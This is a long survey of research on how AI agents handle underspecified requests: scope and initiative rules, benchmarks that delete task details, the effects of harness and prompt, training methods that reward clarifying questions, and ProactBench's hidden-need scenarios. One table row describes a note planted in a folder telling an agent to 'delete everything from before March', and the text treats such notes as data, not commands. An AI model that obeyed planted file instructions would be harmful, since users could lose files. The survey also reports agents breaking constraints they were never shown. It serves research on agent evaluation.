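The Model Spec's examples include instructions that reduce an assistant's initiative and instructions that increase it. A shop tells its assistant, "Don't proactively mention other stores or their products," while a traveller says, "Go ahead and book everything through my saved travel account." However, the rules on scope and side effects belong to the highest level, which neither developers nor users can override. The traveller can give the assistant a wide scope but cannot remove the requirement to have one, so the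 assistant still checks its plan before booking.

Customers can also set a different level of initiative for each kind of action. The folder's owner might write, "Rename and move files without asking, but show me a list before you delete anything." The best wording may depend on the model. OpenAI has published separate prompting guides for eight models, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6, according to Tech Dev Notes' *OpenAI Docs* (2026).

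OpenAI adjusts some of this behaviour between versions. According to its release notes, it updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 to use fewer teaser-style phrases such as "If you want…", which assistants often use to introduce unrequested help. That month it also released GPT-5.4 Thinking, which can show its plan at the start of a response so users can redirect it partway through.

### What the rules leave to judgement

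The published rules give fairly clear guidance on what the agent should do with the folder by default, but the agent still has to interpret the request.

| Possible action | Likely default under the rules | What the agent still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Give files consistent names | Do it and report it | Whether other documents link to the old names |
| Delete old slide decks | Ask first, or archive them | Whether the user has already agreed to deletion |
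| Move the salary sheet | Point out the problem and offer to move it | Whether "tidy" already covers the move |
| Email a link to everyone attending | Do not send it without permission | Whether an earlier message gave permission |
| Follow a note in the folder saying "delete everything from before March" | Do not treat the note as a command | Whether the user wanted the agent to follow such notes |

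The last row reflects a default shared by OpenAI and Microsoft that text in a file has no authority by itself. In October 2025, OpenAI clarified that a model may sometimes treat tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. On this basis, following a note to keep drafts for the auditors would be easier to justify than following a note to delete them. Keeping drafts because of an outdated note only leaves the folder cluttered, but if the note to delete them is wrong, the user may lose files.

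The companies also express their expectations differently. OpenAI proposes recording each scope in a partly structured form, with fields such as permitted tools, latest finishing time and maximum cost, so that the platform can check and enforce it. Anthropic writes mainly for Claude itself and uses human terms such as "wisdom" because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts. A structured record lets a harness block an email or stop an agent that has run out of time, but not detect whether the agent has interpreted "tidy" too broadly, which still depends on the model's judgement or on asking the user.

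## Tests that remove information from a request

Developers want their models to infer what they can and ask about the rest. To test this, researchers often take a complete task that already has a way to check the result, delete or blur a detail, and compare a model's results on the two versions. Because they know exactly what is missing, they know what a useful clarifying question would be about.

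These tests usually score an agent against the original task. For full marks, the agent must recover the deleted detail by inferring it, finding it or asking for it. A sensible guess that differs from the original detail counts as a failure.

### One task altered in three ways

Pu and colleagues give an example from TheAgentCompany, a set of office tasks in a simulated software company. An agent has to make a formatted copy of a spreadsheet's data, with sky-blue header cells and horizontally centred values. The researchers obscure the colour and the alignment in three ways.

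| Version | Header cells | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Sky blue, with the exact colour code | Horizontally centred |
| Deleted | "Change the background color" | "Make sure all cell values are in their cells" |
| Vague | "a specific shade of blue" | Centred |
| Generic | "an appropriate color" | "suitably aligned" |

The agent can tell from the vague version that the user has a particular shade in mind, which is a good reason to ask. The generic version seems to leave the choice to the agent, and a user who wrote it might be happy with grey. But only sky blue meets the original requirement, whichever version the agent receives. The deleted version also contains an instruction that few people would write, since cell values are always in their cells.

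### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

A model that doesn't ask for clarification may have missed the ambiguity, or it may have noticed it and answered anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to separate these possibilities using 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset, of which 425 had one clear reading and 575 had several. "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. The dataset adds detail to ambiguous questions to produce 2,460 clear ones, which reverses the usual method of removing detail from clear requests.

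Su and Cardie tested ten models, the newest of which was GPT-4.1, in three settings. In the first, the models answered the questions. In the second, they judged whether each question was ambiguous. In the third, a behavioural analysis, a model judge checked whether the answers contained a refusal or a clarifying question. The table shows results for five of the models without retrieved documents.

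| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

GPT-4o called four-fifths of the ambiguous questions ambiguous but asked a clarifying question about only one in 200. No model asked about more than 5% of them. GPT-4o also called most of the clear questions ambiguous, as the middle column shows, so its high score partly reflects a tendency to call questions ambiguous whether or not they are. This suggests that the models recognized ambiguity less reliably than the paper's title implies. The instructions in the answering setting also discouraged clarifying questions by telling models to answer directly.

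Su and Cardie then repeated the tests with relevant Wikipedia passages. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but the models asked for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking about ambiguous questions halved to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 0.3%. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable. A model can learn from a passage about the 1982 film who played Annie in it, but not which version the user meant.

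### What agents can recover in longer tasks

An agent on a long task can look for missing information before it asks. In LHAW, their test of such tasks, Pu and colleagues therefore classify gaps by what happens when agents try the task. A language model first splits a complete task into pieces of information and rates how much each one matters and how easily an agent could guess it. The name of an output file is impossible to guess, for example, but an agent might find an input file by listing the folder's contents. The researchers delete one or two pieces, run agents on the result several times, and put each altered task into one of three classes:

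- **Outcome-critical:** every attempt fails.
- **Divergent:** some attempts succeed, but the attempts end differently.
- **Benign:** the agents reliably infer what is missing and succeed.

The researchers discarded altered tasks that had become different but complete requests. Of 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany, they discarded 18 and classified 146 as outcome-critical, 54 as divergent and 15 as benign. Agents could rarely fill in the missing details reliably, but the researchers had deliberately looked for details that mattered.

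The final test has 285 altered tasks from three sources, including MCP-Atlas, which covers software tool use, and SWE-Bench Pro, which covers code repair. Pu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Sonnet, and Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, but did not test Opus on code repair. The table shows the average share of tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Source | Altered tasks | Complete version | Altered, no user | Altered, simulated user available |
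|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 100 | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 85 | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 91% | 73% | 79% |

The size of the initial drop depends partly on how the researchers chose the tasks, because they started with tasks that agents could do and then included many deletions that had made agents fail. How much agents recover by asking questions is more informative. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 100% of the complete versions of the 50 outcome-critical tasks from MCP-Atlas. With information removed, it succeeded on 14% when it had no user to ask and 70% when it had one.

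Models differed greatly in how often they asked clarifying questions. On the code repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. But GPT-5.2 also asked questions that helped little. On MCP-Atlas, it asked in 97% of attempts and gained less than half as much per question as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

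These rates are far higher than the ones Su and Cardie found. The models are newer, but they also had a tool for asking questions and often could not finish without an answer. The two results show that how often a model asks depends heavily on the situation, so a single overall rate means little.

Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. Across 300 attempts, the model asked 266 questions when told the user was waiting to help, and 124 when told the user was a busy executive. Its average score on the tasks' intermediate checks rose by 25.6 points with the waiting user and by 16.7 with the executive, so the 142 extra questions gained about nine points. The model also asked more when the missing detail was critical, so the instructions weren't the only influence on how often it asked.

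### Missing goals, context and constraints

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, examined how the kind of missing information affects an agent's work, and how much depends on the harness. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One was complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. In a task about counting the lines in a file, for example, the ambiguous goal is to produce a suitable summary of the file, while the version with a missing goal names only the file.

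The researchers ran five models (two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses, three times per version, for a total of 20,160 runs. They checked separately whether the agent finished the original task and whether it obeyed the original constraints. A run counted as a success only if the agent did both.

| Version | Finished | Obeyed constraints | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
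| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents usually failed to finish the original task when the request lacked a clear goal or context. When only the constraints were missing, they finished as often as they did with the full request but broke rules. The second result is more worrying for users, because they can't tell from a finished task that anything went wrong.

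The 0% success rate shows that agents did not recover the missing rules, but it does not show how often they acted unreasonably. The researchers applied the original constraints even when the agent had no way to see them. In one scheduling task, they removed the ban on accessing protected material from the request but still failed any agent that accessed it. A careful agent might infer some of these bans, such as one on reading stored passwords, but others may be impossible to guess.

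Agents succeeded less often when information was missing than when it was ambiguous, for all three kinds of information. Pu and colleagues found the reverse in one comparison. On office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 29.6% of the time after deletions and 19.2% after vague replacements. The wording may explain the difference. An ambiguous request still provides useful information if the right reading is among several candidates, whereas a phrase such as "the file" provides almost none and makes the request look complete.

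How often agents asked questions depended heavily on the harness. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs with ambiguous or missing information, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. The best harness also depended on the model. Moving from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success rate by 8.6 points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. The two OpenAI models had the top results when requests were complete but came last on average when information was ambiguous or missing. A ranking based on complete requests may therefore mislead someone choosing an agent for vague ones.

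Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test, so a run that stopped to ask normally counted as unfinished. To estimate what an answer would have achieved, Huang and colleagues calculated

*J*<sub>clar</sub> = (1 − *C*)*J* + *CF*.

Here *J* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if not, and *C* is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if not. *F* is the average success of the same model and harness on the complete version. A run in which the agent asks a question therefore gets the agent's average score with full information.

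By this estimate, answers would raise success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints are missing. Agents seldom asked about constraints, perhaps because they could finish the task without them. These estimates may be too high, since they assume that one question would recover everything the researchers had removed.

### Research reports that answer a different question

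Deep research agents search for sources repeatedly and write long reports with citations. Wen and colleagues tested three of them on questions they had made less detailed by removing limits on scope (such as a period or population), replacing technical terms with general ones, removing preferences about the answer, or doing all three. They sorted the responses by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption and carried on, or did not indicate that anything was missing. The table shows the results on the largest set, ResearchQA, with all three changes made to 499 questions.

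| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

On another set, DeepResearch Bench, DR Tulu stated an assumption in 51% of cases, so this behaviour also varies with the kind of question.

Scores for meeting the original request fell by 60% to 65% on ResearchQA and by 26% to 53% on the other two sets. For the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly. Accurate citations therefore don't show that a report answers the question the user had in mind.

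One question asks about inhaling tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, to treat bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the researchers removed the mention of the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. But the shorter question is still complete, and a general report is a fair answer to it. Calling DR Tulu "unaware" assumes that something was missing for it to notice. Pu and colleagues try to discard such cases, but this one remains in their results.

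In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports from agents that did not notice the missing information. This does not show that stating an assumption makes a report worse. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may miss mild gaps, which they can often fill correctly, and notice gaps that leave more doubt. The score also doesn't count the benefit of letting the user correct a stated assumption.

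### Why stating everything does not solve the problem

If models guess badly, users and developers could try to state every requirement. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested this approach for developers, who write one set of instructions for an application that many people will use. They drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt in the main test stated ten of the 20, and the researchers checked whether the models also met the other ten.

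In tests of Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases, almost as if the developer had written it down. The models were less dependable in the remaining cases, and leaving a requirement out lowered compliance by 22.6 points on average.

The models reliably met 70.7% of unstated requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. A developer can therefore leave out much of what suits almost every user, but should state the requirements that apply only in special cases.

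Models also met unstated requirements less consistently than stated ones. When the researchers switched to a newer version of a model, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. Compliance with unstated requirements also varied from prompt to prompt more than twice as much as compliance with stated ones. A travel assistant might remind users about visas throughout testing and stop after an update, even though the developer's instructions had not changed.

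However, models followed requirements less reliably when the prompt included all of them. They met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the same prompt, average compliance fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. Some requirements conflicted, such as those on formatting, but models also failed to follow instructions that had no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's compliance with an instruction to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3 percentage points.

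Yang and colleagues got better results by stating only some requirements. For Llama, using an automatic search to choose which ones to include raised average compliance by 3.8 points and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. The search requires an existing list of requirements and a way to test them, which most people making a single request don't have. The models are also old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may handle long lists better.

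### When the request changes during the conversation

People also reveal details gradually and change their minds. Tack, Laban and Neville simulated this in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) by working backwards from complete tasks. Each conversation ends with the original request, so the task's original check still applies. In earlier messages, the user may reveal a detail, revise one or switch tasks. For example, a user might look for a restaurant in New York, mention being vegan, change the location to Brooklyn and then ask to book a table.

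The researchers tested nine models on 450 tasks, with two changes of each kind per conversation. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 99% to 80.5% on school mathematics, from 80% to 71% on database queries, from 65% to 57% on web research, and from 86% to 80% on code repairs. Three models fell to zero on the code repairs. At least one of them, GPT-5.1, had reached the limit of 100 tool calls per message, so its score does not measure how well it understood the request.

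Switching tasks usually lowered scores the most. In mathematics, GPT-5.5 scored 96% after two reveals, 97% after two revisions and 87.5% after two switches. Tack and colleagues added a correct summary of the user's current request to every message. This raised the model's score on database queries after task switches from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored when the user asked for everything at once. Part of the drop therefore came from losing track of the request, but old material in the conversation also seemed to interfere.

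The user has stated everything by the last message, so the test does not measure how well a model guesses missing details. But it suggests that a late answer to a clarifying question may help the model less than the same detail given at the start. When the user revealed details in stages, without changing any of them, GPT-5.5's score on web research fell from 65% to 46%. The exact size of the loss is uncertain, because the figure comes from 100 tasks and the model did better in the more complicated conversations.

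### How closely the tests resemble real requests

When researchers delete details from a request, they choose what is missing, and real users may leave out different things. Wen and colleagues tried to address this by studying three junior researchers who used DR Tulu for two weeks and rewrote their questions until they were satisfied. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. Of these final questions, 45% added scope, 37% added terminology and 33% added preferences, and some added more than one.

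The team then asked GPT-4o to tell the artificial questions from the human originals, and it was right only 58% of the time in one trial and 54% in another. This is encouraging, but three researchers are a small sample, and another detector might do better. Logs could provide a broader basis, and *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice* uses them to identify five common kinds of information missing from programmers' requests.

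Another approach starts with requests that people left vague and adds the missing details. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 653 questions with photographs from Korean online communities, such as "How do I remove this?", and wrote an explicit version of each. Six models scored 8 to 22 points higher on the explicit versions. GPT-5 rose from 48.0% to 57.6%. With web search, it scored 55.6% on the original questions, so searching did not fully make up for the missing detail.

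This supports the basic finding that omissions matter in real requests. The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the explicit questions also describe what is in the photograph. For example, one names the video game in the picture, so the model doesn't have to recognise it. In a pilot with 100 English questions, the gain was only 3 to 7 points.

Simulated users are another weakness. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played customers in 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative than the people, gave more information at the start and showed less uncertainty. Agents also succeeded more often with them. More capable models did not consistently simulate users more realistically.

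*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulation overestimated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user changed success rates by up to 9 points, more than some of the gains from asking questions in LHAW.

The simulated user in LHAW also has the exact detail that the researchers deleted. A real user who asked for a coloured header might have no shade in mind, so asking about it would not help. The improvements after asking are therefore best read as showing how much a question can help when the user has a clear answer.

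Accepting only one correct result causes the opposite problem, because it can make agents look worse than their users would judge them. Zhou and colleagues used customer-service tasks in which an agent passes an automatic check only if the company's database ends in one expected state. The results of this check had little relation to how people rated the same conversations. Many of the tests in this section rely on similar checks, so an unknown number of the failures they count are guesses that a real user would have accepted.

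## Experiments in teaching models to ask

Models often guess when asking a question would serve the user better, and how often they ask varies widely with the prompt and the harness. Researchers have tried to reduce this guessing by training models differently and by dividing the work between agents. Which remedy makes sense depends partly on why models guess.

### Why training may favour a guess

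Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare possible replies to the same message, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that this discourages questions. A rater who sees only the next reply may prefer a complete answer to a question, even if the answer rests on a guess, because a question becomes useful only after the user has replied.

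Zhang and colleagues present this explanation as speculation, but they tested a remedy. They simulated several users who each meant something different by the same question. These users answered the model's clarifying question, and the researchers ranked the model's first reply by how many users got the answer they wanted. A direct answer won any tie, so that the model would not learn to ask needlessly. Three small models trained on these rankings scored 4% to 5% better than models trained on rankings of single replies. The measure rewards finding every correct answer and giving no wrong ones.

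Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, compared rewards more directly. They trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B either on the value of its next reply or on the value of the conversations that might follow it. The reward for a reply *m* in the second case is

*R*(*m*) = E[*S* − min(*λT*, 1) + *J*],

averaged over simulated continuations of the conversation. *S* is success at the task, *T* is the amount of text, *λ* sets the penalty for length, and *J* is a model judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was. On a document-editing task, rewards that looked one to three turns ahead produced better documents with less text than rewards for the next reply.

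One of their examples shows how the choice of reward matters. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user did not want, and another asks about the user's preferences. The code scored higher when the reward was for immediate helpfulness. Both replies scored zero when the reward was for task success, since the code was wrong and the question contained no solution. The question scored much higher when the reward looked two or three turns ahead, because the user's answer led to correct code.

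These experiments show that rewarding a small model for later outcomes can teach it to ask clarifying questions, but they do not show how much single-reply training contributes to guessing in large commercial assistants.

### Other possible causes

A model may also guess because its training examples rarely call for anything else. Saparina and Lapata found this when they trained a model to give several answers to ambiguous questions and one answer to clear ones. Their conversational data contained almost eight clear questions for every ambiguous one, and a model trained on that mixture found all the valid answers to only 15.5% of ambiguous test questions. When they repeated the ambiguous examples until they outnumbered the clear ones three to one, the model found all the valid answers to 61.0%.

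The reward scored a single reply in both cases, so giving a model credit for acknowledging other readings can help stop it from settling on one, even without looking ahead. Training on examples of good questions also works to some extent. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) describes a coding model, ClarifyCoder, that asked questions in 63.61% of its replies to problems that needed clarification. Its rate of good questions was 51.93%, more than double that of the models it was compared with.

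Another possibility is that models do not notice what is missing. The evidence for this comes mainly from *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an early test of asking clarifying questions in software work. It first appeared in February 2025, and the researchers later added newer models. They took 500 real software problems and had GPT-4o write a shorter report of each, leaving out details such as code and error messages. A simulated user had the full report.

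By default, the agents almost never asked questions. When the researchers required them to ask, their success rates were up to 74% higher than those of agents that had only the short report. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku reached up to 80% of the success rate they had with complete reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues then gave agents a mixture of complete and shortened reports. One prompt merely allowed questions, while another stressed that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often four of the six models asked a question within their first three turns.

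| Model | Short report, questions allowed | Complete report, questions allowed | Short report, questions urged | Complete report, questions urged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When urged to ask questions, Llama asked about nearly everything, which suggests that it could not tell complete reports from incomplete ones. Rewarding it for asking would not fix this unless the training also taught it to notice missing information. Claude Sonnet 4 could largely tell which reports were incomplete but often did not ask until the prompt urged it to, which better fits the explanation based on training incentives. Different models may therefore guess for different reasons.

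### Separating detection from coding

An agent that is fixing code may have trouble noticing what the user has not told it. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, March 2026) divides the two jobs between agents. A main agent explores and edits the code, while an intent agent monitors the record of that work for signs of missing information. If the intent agent detects a gap, the system asks a question, and the main agent continues with the answer. Because the monitoring is continuous, questions can arise partway through the task as well as at the start.

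With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this two-agent system solved 69.4% of underspecified software tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about the study's June revision, gives 54.8% for an agent that could not ask and 70.4% for one with complete instructions. The single agent recovered 6.4 of the 15.6 percentage points lost to missing information, and the two-agent system recovered 14.6.

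Timing may explain part of the difference. According to the same post, 43.9% of the single agent's questions came in the late stages of its work, when it had probably committed to an approach. The two-agent system asked 85% of its questions in the early and middle stages.

The system also asked mostly on tasks that were hard for the agent that could not ask. It asked on 68.8% of tasks, with an average of 3.06 questions on each. It solved 76.92% of the remaining tasks, about the same as the other agent (77.56%). These figures imply that on the tasks where it asked, it solved about 66%, compared with about 44% for the other agent.

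This restraint depended on the model. With Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, the system also solved 69.40% of tasks, but it asked questions on 87% of them, averaging 8.71 questions on each of those tasks. Across all tasks, a developer would have to answer more than three times as many questions for the same success rate.

*CONTRA* (2026) argues that methods that let the model decide whether to ask, including the one by Edwards and Schuster, often miss necessary questions. Its own method looks for many possible questions and keeps those whose answers would change what the program does. With a limit of five questions, this method balanced asking necessary questions and avoiding needless ones better than the two-agent method did on all four models tested, including GPT-5.5.

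### Rewarding what the questions recover

Instead of adding a second agent, Pranav M R and colleagues trained the assistant to ask better questions. Their October 2026 study put into practice the problem of clarifying a request with few questions. They hid between 1 and 15 details of an image description and let Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, question a simulated user before writing a description of its own. If *k* is the number of hidden details, the reward for the whole conversation was

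*r* = (hidden details the description got right) / *k*.

The model made 32 attempts at each request, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average for that request. This limits how much training rewards guesswork. If the model can guess from the request alone that a beach scene contains sand, it will do so in most attempts, which raises the average along with the individual scores. An attempt scores above the average mainly when its questions uncover something the others missed.

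During training, the assistant could ask at most *k* questions. The study compared the trained model only with the same model before this training, so it cannot show whether this method is better than other ways of teaching a model to ask.

With *k* questions and a patient simulated user, training raised the share of hidden details the model recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without any questions, the trained model recovered 13.6% and the untrained one 14.8%, so training had improved the model's questions rather than its guesses. When the trained model could decide when to stop asking, it stopped too early and recovered less.

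The researchers also trained a version with simulated users who might stop answering. They hoped it would learn to ask the most valuable questions first, but it did not seem to. With impatient users and a budget of *k* questions, this version recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the version trained on patient users.

### Answering several readings at once

Saparina and Lapata avoid the extra turn by training a model to list the possible readings of a request and answer each one. For an ambiguous question, the reward is recall, the share of valid answers that the model finds. For a clear question, it is precision, the share of the model's answers that are valid.

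If a question has three valid answers and the model gives two of them plus an invented one, its recall is 2/3. If a clear question has one right answer and the model gives it plus a wrong one, its precision is 1/2. Each valid answer counts only once, so the model gains nothing by repeating one in different words. Training requires a set of correct answers for each question, but nobody has to write out the question's possible interpretations or any clarifying questions.

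The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, separately on conversational questions and on database requests. The table compares the trained model with the same model when it was only prompted to list interpretations.

| Measure | Conversation, prompted | Conversation, trained | Databases, prompted | Databases, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions with every valid answer found | 45.5% | 61.0% | 3.8% | 74.1% |
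| Precision on clear questions | 40.6% | 40.7% | 18.8% | 74.7% |

In conversation, the model covered more readings but was just as prone to inventing them. Fewer than half of its answers to clear questions were valid, so a user with a simple question would often have to pick the right answer from a list. The reward design may contribute to this, because it doesn't penalize spurious answers to ambiguous questions, which made up most of the training examples. The database results were better in both respects, perhaps because software can check exactly whether two queries return the same result.

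A list helps only if each stated reading matches the answer beside it. Three annotators checked 172 pairs of readings and answers, and judged that the two matched in 90.0% of the conversation pairs and 91.7% of the database pairs. The study did not test whether users find the answer they want faster in a list than by answering a clarifying question.

### Accuracy against effort

The methods require different things of the user and produce different gains. Their scores come from different tasks and models, so readers cannot use the table to rank them.

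| Method | Change in accuracy | Questions | Work for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Schuster | Tasks solved: 61.2% to 69.4% | 3.06 per task when it asks | Answer during the work |
| Pranav M R and colleagues | Details recovered: 27.7% to 78.2% | People answered 2.81, down from 4.90 | Read and write longer messages |
| Wu and colleagues | Task scores up 18.5% on average | Asks about 52.8% of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% | Answer some needless questions |
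| Saparina and Lapata | All readings covered: 45.5% to 61.0% in conversation | None | Choose from a list |

Teaching a model to ask more can also make it ask when it should not. After Wu and colleagues trained their model, it answered 72.32% of clear questions directly, down from 90.40%. If most questions were clear, that loss could outweigh the benefit.

The number of questions is also a poor measure of effort by itself. When Pranav M R and colleagues tested their assistant with people, participants answered 43% fewer questions than with the untrained model. But on average the questions were about 21 words longer and the answers about 17 words longer, so the exchanges contained 37% more words. Participants still finished sooner, in an average of 440 seconds instead of 534. Whether one demanding question is less tiring than two easy ones probably depends on the person, and the study did not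 measure mental effort.

### From simulated users to people

Nearly all of this training relies on simulated users, who are often more cooperative than people. The best evidence that the gains carry over to real users comes from a preregistered study by Pranav M R and colleagues, in which 76 people described pictures in their own words and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. Questions from the trained assistant raised the similarity between the final description and a full description of the picture by 0.035, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.018 for the untrained assistant. For the generated images, the improvements were 0.016 and 0.009 respectively. The trained assistant was clearly better, but the improvements were small, and the researchers caution that higher similarity need not mean greater satisfaction.

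Wu and colleagues did measure satisfaction, by asking 201 online workers to turn a rough idea into a document with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original one, and people spent 10.4% less time. The trained model was also 15.6% faster than the original model with a prompt to ask questions, which one participant criticised for asking "the same questions over and over". Some users of the trained model also had to repeat themselves. But the study required at least eight turns, so it is weak evidence of how people would react to questions when they just want a quick result.

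The simulated users stopped answering based on how many questions they had been asked, regardless of how good the questions were. Real participants stopped earlier with the better assistant, perhaps because they felt they had already said enough. An assistant trained with a simulation that leaves this out could learn to keep asking after the user is satisfied.

The coding results are harder to extend to real users because they depend on what the user knows. In the test by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, the simulated user could name the files that needed changing, which a person reporting a bug often cannot do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 59.5% of the problems where it got this information and 37.9% of the others, although the two groups of problems may have differed in difficulty.

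*TOM-SWE* describes a coding agent that builds a model of each user. Professional developers who used it at work for three weeks found it useful 86% of the time. That figure covers the whole system, including what it had learned from earlier sessions, so it does not show how much asking questions helped.

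## Tests of whether models notice unstated needs

Some complete requests still leave out something the user would want. Suppose a shop worker asks an assistant to summarize eight weeks of till records on one page. The assistant has everything it needs to do this. But the worker has also mentioned a meeting with the store manager next Wednesday, and the records show almost no errors. The worker plans to ask for more responsibility at the meeting and would probably welcome help preparing for it.

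This scenario comes from ProactBench, a May 2026 test by Harfi and colleagues. Like most tests of this kind, it hides a need in the context and checks whether the model raises it.

### How ProactBench hides a need

Each ProactBench scenario has an opening request, a hidden goal and two or three clues. A language model called the planner decides when to reveal each clue, and a simulated user works it into an ordinary message. The assistant sees only the conversation and has to connect details from different messages, because the planner reveals at most one main clue in each. The simulated users write in 24 styles, including terse, chatty and blunt ones.

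The researchers recorded 198 conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant. They chose 624 moments in these conversations that test three types of need, gave 16 models the conversation up to each moment, and had each model write the next reply. A model judge, GPT-5.4, marked each reply as a pass, a partial pass or a fail.

| Type | Stage of the conversation | What a passing reply does | Moments |
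|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent | Early | Infers a need from one detail | 201 |
| Critical | Middle | Combines several details into a new conclusion | 232 |
| Recovery | After the user says the task is finished | Adds a useful next step based on an earlier detail | 191 |

In an emergent case, a user who is preparing drawings for a design review mentions that the coordinator is away. A passing reply points out that the absence could delay the project. In a critical case, a user plans food for a two-night trip and later mentions some ripe tomatoes. A passing reply points out that the tomatoes will spoil before the user gets home.

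The earlier example of loading a car for an event installation shows how the judge scores recovery. The user has discussed the equipment in detail, and now says that the written materials are final and that they will load the hatchback after work. GPT-5.5 passed with a checklist that included the projector, its power cable, an extension cord and a backup copy of the files, and it suggested packing the car that night. Qwen3.5-397B praised the plan, noted that the tripod would fit in the hatchback and offered further help. It mentioned earlier details but failed because it added nothing the user could act on.

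### Why follow-up was the hardest part

Fifteen of the 16 models had their lowest pass rate on recovery, even though its criteria were more lenient than those for the other two types. The table shows pass rates for six of the models.

| Model | Emergent | Critical | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.7% | 75.4% | 37.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.1% | 58.6% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.9% | 63.0% | 17.0% |
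| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2% | 65.5% | 11.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67.4% | 64.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 33.8% | 18.5% | 8.9% |

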